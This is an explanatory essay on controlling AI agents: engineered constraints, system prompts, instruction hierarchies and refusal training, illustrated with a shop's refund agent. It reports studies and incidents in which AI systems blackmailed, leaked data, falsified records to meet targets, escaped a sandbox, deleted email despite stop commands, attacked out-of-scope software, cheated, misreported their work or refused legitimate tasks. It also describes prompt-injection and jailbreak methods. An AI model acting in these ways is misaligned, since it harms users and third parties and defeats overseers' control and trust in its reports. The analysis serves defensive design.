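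ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, checked only seven of the 15 actions, fewer than a control in the kernel could. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only certain kinds of kernel event. Good coverage would not make a control safe, because an action counts as "checked" even if a badly written rule then allows it.

Progent and CaMeL both run inside the harness, so by this analysis they leave the same five paths open. Progent relies on the assumption that every outside effect passes through a tool call. This is reasonable for the support agent while it has only its three narrow tools, because the refund function is then its only way to pay anyone. Once the agent can run programs to process spreadsheets, the rules on tool calls no longer cover everything it can do, so the shop also needs the sandbox described earlier.

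## System prompts: rules the model is asked to follow

The shop can enforce a $50 refund limit in code, but it can't write code that reliably determines whether "the lid sits a bit funny" means that a kettle is faulty. Rules that depend on the meaning of a customer's words usually go into the system prompt, and the model has to interpret them.

### Where the priority comes from

The model receives a single stretch of text, in which the harness inserts special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the results of tool calls. These markers are only labels, so a model not trained on what they mean would have no basis for ranking the shop's rules above a stranger's email.

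*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed teaching models to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then the model's own output, and finally tool results. The paper compared earlier models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would resist most injections, but it would also ignore a customer who asked for a reply in Spanish. Wallace and colleagues therefore prepared separate training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. They split a compatible request, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer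 as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the model is asked to list the main verbs in a text that is itself a command to become a greeting bot, and the correct answer lists the verbs in that command.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at defending its system prompt against extraction. Its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rose by more than 30%, even though the new training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

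Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. That doesn't quite fit the support agent, which receives customers' emails through a tool and is supposed to act on requests like "please refund my kettle". The operator has to explain in the system prompt that the agent should consider requests in emails but not let them change the refund rules.

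OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level. Operators and users can override a larger set of defaults but not a small set of hard rules. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, has them obey operators and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025).

The ranking is hard to teach. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may fail a test because it misunderstood an instruction rather than because it ranked it wrongly, that conflicts can be subtle, and that a model can learn to refuse too much. The paper's training data raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, which still leaves about one failure in 17.

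Newer methods mostly change the training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of text-processing instructions and generates the answer to each using a Python program rather than a model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking from the three or four levels of earlier published methods to five. It also repeats the common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for separating instructions from data.

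### Rules that conflict with a goal

Rules are easiest to follow when they don't interfere with the task. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested rules that did. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company under a system prompt that made serving American interests the model's main goal. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction and would replace the model that day with one that had opposite goals.

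In one scenario, the model also learned that the executive behind the change was having an affair. In another, a competitor asked it for confidential defense blueprints. The researchers closed off honest alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind.

They then added three rules to the system prompt. The model must not jeopardize human safety, must not spread information about personal affairs or use it as leverage, and must not disclose confidential information outside the company. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

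| Behavior of Claude Opus 4 | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed the executive | 96% | 37% |
| Leaked the blueprints | 96% | 75% |

The rules plainly prohibited both blackmail and leaks, but they prevented more than half of the blackmail and less than a quarter of the leaks. The pressure seems to have mattered more than the access, because in control runs with no goal conflict and no threat of replacement, none of the 16 models tested attempted blackmail, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, in a single run.

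These scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic acknowledges that placing the important facts side by side may have encouraged the model to use them. But the artificial setting may not have exaggerated the problem. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated it was a test. Anthropic knew of no such case outside a simulation when it published the results.

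Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, used a much simpler setting, a grid of 16 squares where the agent must reach a green goal. One rule in the system prompt prohibited stepping on red squares, another prohibited picking up a blue key, and a third required the agent to pick up a yellow ball before opening any door. Six models played each of twelve layouts ten times with the rule and ten times without it, for 1,440 runs in total.

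Average compliance ranged from 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 100% for o4 mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash never obeyed the rule about red squares, even where a safe route existed. The rules also made the agents worse at their task. In a layout with a simple detour around the red squares, adding the rule cut the success rate from 80% to 14%.

Some of the compliance was accidental. Llama 4 Scout left the blue key alone 95% of the time, compared with 30% for Llama 4 Maverick, largely because Scout was bad at picking things up. Potham's suggestion that positive wording helps has the same problem. All six models obeyed the "always" rule about the ball every time, but an agent can also obey that rule by failing to open any doors.

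The models in both studies are now old. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has since been updated with results for models from 2026, and it uses a more ordinary kind of pressure. Each of its 40 scenarios combines a system prompt containing ethical, legal or safety rules with a task that has a performance target.

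In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and may invite only those who meet the medical criteria. The user wants at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a lab value of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that these 25 values were data-entry errors and overwrote them with lower ones.

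The 12 current models broke the rules in 0% to 62.8% of runs, and nine broke them in at least a quarter of runs. The table compares four of the current models with their predecessors on the same scenarios.

| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.3% (4.5) | 0.0% (4.7) |
| GPT | 6.3% (5.1) | 21.2% (5.5) |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% (3.0) | 43.8% (3.1) |
| Grok | 40.0% (4.1) | 62.8% (4.20) |

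Of these changes, only the increases for GPT and Grok are too large to be easily explained by chance. An operator who upgrades therefore can't assume that the new model will follow an existing prompt as well as the old one did. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Other language models judged the runs, and no human checked their verdicts. Every run included the rules, so the benchmark doesn't show how many violations the rules prevented. Li and colleagues present it as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in practice.

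Clearer wording would probably not have prevented most of these violations. When the researchers later had each model evaluate its own runs, Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations unethical, and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 unethical. Read-only patient records would have stopped the agent from overwriting the lab values, although it could still have put false numbers in its report.

An operator can create a similar conflict by accident. Suppose the shop's system prompt includes a rule to grant every justified refund and a target of keeping refunds below 2% of sales. The model then has a reason to find claims unjustified. Phrasing the target gently may not help much. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 10 of 40 runs where the task only mentioned a target, and in 7 of 40 where it required the result. Anthropic advises caution about strongly instructing a model to pursue a particular goal, and the shop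 could leave the target out.

### Rules with more than one reading

Li and colleagues also describe agents that misread their role. Under pressure to meet a target, an agent whose job was to report results started to act as if its job were to fix them.

Small differences in the setting can change how models respond to a rule. In two of the scenarios, the agent checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and wrote up the findings. Across the models, the agent broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when writing a journal submission, compared with 4.5% when writing an application to renew a research grant. Two scenarios are too few to explain the gap, but a developer who had tested only the grant application would have been far too confident in the rule.

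A clear rule can still be wrong for a particular case. The shop told its agent to refund only orders that the database lists as delivered, because it didn't want to pay for parcels still on their way. Read literally, the rule also denies a refund to someone whose parcel was lost in the post. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of a higher-ranked instruction as well as the letter, but a model can only guess at the spirit if the operator leaves out the reason. The shop could add one sentence giving the reason and another about lost parcels.

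### Instructions that other text outweighs

An ordinary document can cause the same problem as a hostile command hidden in an email. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example involving a model that OpenAI had been using internally and that could work by itself for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack.

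The model followed the contest's own instructions, under which participants submit results as a public pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in it, found one, and opened the pull request.

OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model followed the contest's instructions over the Slack instruction. It also doesn't say whether the Slack instruction was in the system prompt or a user's message, though Wallace's ranking places both above a document the model reads during its work.

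The case is also evidence against the sandbox, an engineering control that failed. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the same barrier. The sandbox and those models' lack of persistence had both been protecting OpenAI, and nobody could tell how much each contributed until a more persistent model arrived.

OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The company gives no figures.

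### Instructions lost in a long context

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, many harnesses replace older parts of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model no longer receives it.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, reported such a loss in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email, and had told it to "Confirm before acting" (Fortune, 2026). This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). In the real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without asking, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

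Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, and that the summary dropped her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop.

These reports all rely on Yue's own posts, but they disagree about the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue was also unsure of the full cause. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, but thought she might have missed one. If so, a conflicting instruction may have contributed.

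A harness can prevent this kind of loss by supplying standing rules in full every time it runs the model, rather than summarizing them. Yue's test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, because it was too small to trigger compaction. An email account that blocked the agent from deleting anything would have protected her no matter how much of the conversation was lost.

Keeping the rule in the context may not be enough to make the model follow it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically to remember instructions on such runs made them follow those instructions for longer.

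### What prompts do well

Adding a rule to a system prompt takes almost no work. The shop's manager can write it in plain English without a programmer, and it takes effect the next time the harness runs the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) contrasts this with changing code and retraining the model, both of which take longer. When GPT-4o became too flattering, for example, OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt.

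The same speed makes it easy to introduce mistakes. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist posts, which the company blamed on unauthorized changes to its system prompt. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI edited the prompt at least three times within a week that month, adding and removing lines, including some about politically incorrect claims. A business that relies on a prompt should control who can edit it, as it would for code.

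Prompts can also express rules that code can't. The shop might write:

> Refund an item if the customer's description or photo suggests it arrived broken or doesn't work. If the customer only dislikes it, offer a return instead. If the damage could be normal wear, ask when it first appeared. If the story doesn't fit the product, or you can't tell, pass the case to an employee.

Code that searches emails for words like "cracked" or "broken" would miss a complaint about a kettle with a funny lid, and might refund a customer who wrote that the box was cracked but the kettle was fine. The model can ask the customer whether the lid closes, and can recognize that a report of a shattered towel is implausible. Code should still check recorded facts, such as whether the order exists, whether it belongs to this customer, and whether the shop has already refunded it. Code should also limit the refund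 amount, which caps the loss if the model misjudges a complaint.

According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "The model is never the control". That is too strong if a control is anything that makes harm less likely, since three sentences in a prompt prevented more than half of the blackmail in Anthropic's test. But it is good advice for any harm that the shop couldn't tolerate even once.

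Most of the support agent's work involves no threat, performance target or attacker. In that work, a prompt probably prevents most of the errors the agent would otherwise make for lack of information, such as refunding a parcel that is due tomorrow. But there is little evidence for this, because researchers have mostly tested prompts under pressure, and Neumann and colleagues note that model developers rarely report systematic tests of how well their system prompts work. In the price negotiations described earlier, where buyers were deliberately difficult, rules in the prompt didn't reduce violations.

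The shop can collect some evidence of its own by running each new version of the prompt on old emails, with the refund tool disconnected, and comparing the model's decisions with those of the shop's employees. If the model handles 200 randomly chosen emails without a mistake, its true error rate on similar emails could still be about 1.5%, or 15 in every 1,000. That is probably acceptable for $40 refunds. The test is much less informative about attacks, because few old emails will contain one.

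## Refusal and alignment training

The shop's system prompt contains no rule about forged receipts. If a customer asks the support agent to forge a receipt to cheat his insurer, the model will probably still decline, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests before the shop started using it.

### How training produces a refusal

A language model first learns only to continue text, so it may respond to a request for a forged receipt by writing one. The developer then trains it further to refuse such requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three common methods, which use examples of refusals, human feedback and written principles.

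In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests with good replies. A request for a forged receipt might be paired with a reply that declines and offers a copy of the real one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. Because the same parameters produce every reply, the model also becomes more likely to decline similar requests, such as one for a forged warranty card.

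In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. With human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model usually learns to predict which one they would prefer. In constitutional AI, a model grades the replies against a written list of principles, so people don't have to judge thousands of them.

For an agent, the grader can score actions as well as words. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company taught Astra its Model Spec through many examples of how the principles apply in real situations. It also penalized cheating and unauthorized actions when they came up in other training tasks. A coding agent might lose points for deleting a test that its program failed instead of fixing the program.

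In adversarial training, OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write prompt injections against the model. The model should learn to ignore the injected instructions and still finish the user's task.

All these methods only change how likely each reply is. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question whether they can reliably withstand attacks and keep a model to its intended goals.

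### What the operator can and cannot change

Trained behavior stays with the model. If the shop moves its agent to a different harness, or loses half the system prompt in a badly written summary, the model will still tend to decline the forged receipt. This is also useful in situations where the shop didn't think to write a rule.

The drawback of training is that the shop can't read or edit its results. If the model is too suspicious of honest customers, the manager can add a line to the prompt, but it may not outweigh the training, and only the developer can retrain the model. However, OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusals can be made stricter for users flagged as high-risk, which OpenAI can do without retraining.

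An upgrade can change whether the model reports problems, not just how well it follows the shop's prompt. According to OpenAI's system card, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later version of Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A support agent with that tendency might pass a case to an employee without mentioning that it never found the order.

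OpenAI measured how much a prompt adds to training. It tested its models in simulated email, messaging, project-management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that made mistakes likely. In some runs, the prompt included a confirmation policy, which is a list of actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak.

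| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra did better without the policy than Sol, its predecessor, did with it. Training probably explains much of this difference, although Astra is also more capable and may have understood the confusing tasks better. The policy still helped Astra with payments, reducing unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but it made no real difference to data leaks. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary office work should produce fewer.

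### Resistance to attack

According to the Anthropic figures mentioned earlier, a single prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. In OpenAI's more recent figures for Astra, from its own tests, the share of injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded.

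The improvement was smaller on attacks from Gray Swan. OpenAI used 1,810 of them, covering coding, tool use and computer use, and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. It was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a third as high. The two tests measure different things, but OpenAI's own tests may also overstate Astra's resistance to attacks because they use GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that Astra trained against. OpenAI ran the Gray Swan test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the 8.5% may not be due to training alone.

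Gray Swan collected its attacks in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so the attackers could not have adapted them to Astra. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) showed how much adaptation can matter by testing 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adjusted to each one. The attacks came from automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. The reported attack success rate had been near zero for most of the defenses, but with the adjusted attacks it was above 90% for most of them.

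Three of the 12 defenses trained the model on examples of attacks. One of these had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an automated search. On a selection of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that a determined attacker could break these defenses but don't establish that a typical fraudster would. They also draw a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Models gained meaningful protection only when the attacks used in training kept improving against the current model.

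OpenAI's training with GPT-Red seems closer to this stronger method. OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted jailbreak attackers that adjust to its answers better than earlier models did, including attackers it had not trained against. The failures of 2025 therefore don't show that Astra would fail as easily. The evidence would be more convincing if it came from outsiders who attacked Astra with as much effort as Nasr and colleagues put into their attacks.

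Jailbreaks have become harder to find, according to a December 2025 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covered in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request, compared with minutes for earlier generations of models. But they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

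These gains can also be lost. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals of high-risk requests in response.

### When the harmful request comes from the user

Training against prompt injection teaches a model to distrust instructions in emails, files and web pages. It helps much less when the harmful instruction comes from the user, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026.

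In the exercise described earlier, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had received the prompt in a friendly email with the request "can you run this for me?" The prompt's setup steps included instructions to read the credentials file, encode its contents and upload them.

Each of these steps can be innocent, since developers do ask agents to read credential files and send data to web services. This was a theft because a stranger had written the prompt and controlled the address, but nothing in the context revealed either fact. The instruction also came with the user's authority, which the model's training gives it good reason to respect.

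Anthropic argues that a human contractor would have done the same. This may be a little generous, because encoding credentials before sending them out is odd, and a careful contractor might have asked about it. A developer could train a model to ask too, but it would then interrupt many people who have honest reasons for such requests. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft reliably, by blocking the upload whatever its purpose or by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

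The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When Anthropic's staff posted it in Slack for discussion, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive string of characters to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The shop could make the same mistake as the employee. If the manager copied a "proven customer-service prompt" from a web forum, and it included an instruction to send a copy of every reply to an outside address, the model would treat that instruction as the shop's own rule.

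### Restraint does not always grow with capability

We might expect a more capable model to respect limits better because it understands them better. OpenAI's tests of Astra mostly support this, but AISI's test suggests the opposite.

| Behavior | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
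| Attacked an off-limits part of a hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board it found | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completed an attack on software outside its assigned task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

For the hacking exercise, OpenAI chose extremely hard problems and planted a second target that was easier to reach, in the test software where the agent wasn't supposed to look. Sol often went after this target, but Astra never did, although it solved the real problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI warns that this result covers just two planted targets and doesn't establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

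*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an AISI simulation that tested what an agent would do to software outside the scope of a security test. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and added malicious code to open-source projects. GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three models tested, never completed such an attack.

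AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

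The test has important limits. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks in the public product, and signs of a simulation may also have changed Astra's behavior. But agents have behaved similarly outside simulations. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations, and it later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack.

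The 29.2% figure also reflects both willingness and skill, because failed attacks don't count. Astra is far more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a separate AISI test in which models tried to take over a well-protected simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Some of the increase in completed attacks may therefore come from greater skill, although AISI found that Astra also carried out unauthorized attack activity more often. The cause makes little difference to the people under attack, because a model that becomes more skilled but no more restrained will do more damage when its restraint fails.

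It's hard to say why OpenAI and AISI got such different results. OpenAI built several of its tests after Astra had finished training, so it didn't train the model to pass those tests. A plausible explanation is that Astra learned restraint better for blocked commands and planted prizes than for open-source projects.

Results from more ordinary work are also mixed. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted serious signs of misaligned behavior. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra, or about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

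An earlier AISI study measured how often models cheated in hacking exercises, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts, and found no steady improvement across OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

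OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users what it had done. OpenAI's testing caught these problems before release, but its training had not prevented them.

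OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was better at hacking, with a median run on AISI's company network of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

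The new version also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. thezvi argues that it may therefore have declined despite similar scores. The concern is reasonable because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in Anthropic's simulation when it stated that the situation was real.

### Evidence that training can improve

Some alignment failures respond well to more training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for better training methods. The study covered ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and power seeking.

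Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks for each failure, without access to the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They kept one safety benchmark secret from the agents to test whether the improvement carried over to it.

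Results improved for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found about training on a narrow set of attacks.

Most models in these experiments were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Another experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

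This suggests that training against a known, measurable failure can be quick and cheap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and developers keep training agents to make them more capable. None of the ten failures specifically involves straying from an assigned task, a weakness AISI found in Astra.

AI agents that do alignment research may also make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is too hard to check, so developers could become confident in a model that isn't aligned. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that already had benchmarks, but this doesn't help with failures nobody has learned to measure. Their agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher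 by chance.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every request would never help a criminal, but it would be useless to the shop. Even a milder tendency to refuse can stop a model from helping legitimate customers. For example, a model trained to be careful about chemicals might decline to tell a customer which acid removes limescale from a kettle and whether the fumes are dangerous.

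A model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can handle the harmful ones more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both ways. But making a model stricter without improving this distinction will probably make it refuse more harmless requests too. GPT-6.2 Astra may have this problem, since OpenAI adjusted its refusals after the drop in jailbreak resistance.

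Mistaken refusals affect security professionals more than most users. In the test of remote attacks described earlier, Astra refused every task under the Daybreak Blue permissions. For someone hired to test a client's network, each refusal would be a mistake, whether it came from training or another safeguard.

Safety research can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that caused such an increase. For the small models, they checked only general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so some of the successful methods may have made those models too cautious.

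### Harms that no boundary can express

To write a limit in code, someone has to describe the harm in advance, for example as an amount of money, a file or an internet address. Some harms depend too much on meaning or context for that, so the operator has to rely largely on trained behavior.

An agent can do harm using only permitted actions. Suppose the support agent grants refunds to customers who write confidently and denies them to customers who write poor English. Every refund is below $50 and every order is real, so the code allows them all. According to Socket, in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks Astra once enabled every available action, turned off approval for each, and then scheduled an automation. Stricter permissions could have prevented that, but people who set up automations need to be able to change some of these settings.

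Harmful advice is also hard to block with a fixed limit. If a customer asks how to disable her kettle's automatic shut-off because it keeps interrupting her, following a helpful answer could start a fire. The reply would be ordinary text sent to an approved address. The shop could have a second model check it, but that model would depend on its training too.

Sometimes the danger is clear only from a whole conversation. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the person's intent is usually not clear from any single message. A filter that searched each message for forbidden words would miss many of these conversations.

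An employee who takes over a case also depends on the agent for an honest account of what it has done. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. The harness can accurately log every tool call, but the log helps only if someone reads it.

Finally, a well-trained model can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for. A customer might ask for a refund on a heater and mention that it smells of burning and is still running in her son's bedroom. The refund rules cover the heater's price and delivery date. A well-trained model will tell her to unplug it before discussing the refund, even if neither the shop nor the developer considered such an email. The shop can test the agent on a few similar emails, but only for situations it has thought of.

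## Why constraints are ranked above behavior, and the objections

Only trained behavior will make an agent tell a customer to unplug a heater that smells of burning. A hierarchy that puts training near the bottom therefore needs a good argument behind it. For agents, the argument has four premises:

1. A behavior has some chance of failing each time a situation tests it, and over many tests a failure becomes likely.
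2. An engineered constraint holds whatever the model decides.
3. People can check a constraint by ordinary inspection and testing.
4. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so behavioral failures tend to come together.

If all four premises hold, a developer should use a constraint wherever one can prevent the harm, and rely on behavior only for harms that constraints can't prevent. Each premise needs some qualification.

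### Small chances over many exposures

Let p be the chance that the model does the wrong thing on one exposure, such as one email with a hidden instruction. The chance that it does the right thing is 1 − p. If exposures are independent, the chance that it does the right thing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, the model handles all 100 exposures without failing with probability 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 9.5%.

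| Chance of failure per exposure | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures | 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

An attacker who can send 1,000 emails to a model that resists 99.9% of attacks will probably succeed at least once. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over 10,000 exposures would require a failure rate of about one in a million per exposure.

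Measured rates can differ from the formula. In the prompt injection test of Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned earlier, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. The formula therefore predicts a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 5–6%. Rounding could explain the whole gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% rounds to 0.1% and gives about 5.4% over 100 attempts.

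Another possible reason is that attempts on the same target are not independent. Suppose one target in 20 fails on 2% of attempts and the other 19 never fail, so the average is still 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, an attacker has an 87% chance of success against the weak target and none against the others, an average of 4.3%. An attacker who learns from each attempt has the opposite effect, since later attempts are more likely to succeed. The formula is a rough guide to how risk grows, and a developer who needs the actual figure has to measure it over many attempts.

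The chance of at least one failure matters most for harms that the shop can't tolerate even once. For wrongful $40 refunds, the average loss is a more useful measure. At p = 0.1%, 1,000 exposures cost the shop $40 on average.

### How a constraint fails

The $50 limit in the shop's code rejects a $60 refund whether the model requests it once or a million times. The developer may have written the limit wrongly, but that risk does not grow with repetition in the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a mistake, and that any mistake would let the first attack through. The chance of a failure is then 5% after one attack and still 5% after 10,000. A model that fails on 0.1% of attacks is much safer at first, but after about 50 attacks its chance of having failed at least once passes 5%.

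However, a faulty constraint can do more damage than an unreliable model. An attacker who finds the fault can exploit it every time until someone repairs it, whereas a trick that works on a model once may fail on the next attempt.

The comparison also assumes that the model's output has no effect on whether the constraint works. This is reasonable for a few lines of code that compare two numbers, but less so for a large system that a skilled agent can explore, which is the subject of the second objection below.

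### What people can check

To test the refund limit, the developer can try $49.99, $50.00, $50.01, a negative amount, and two simultaneous requests. She can also read the code. She then has good reason to expect the limit to reject $73.18, even though nobody tried that amount.

Nobody can reliably predict from a model's parameters how it will respond to a particular email, so the developer has to test it on a sample of emails. As a rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. The developer would therefore need about three million clean trials to support a failure rate below one in a million, and would have to repeat them after every upgrade.

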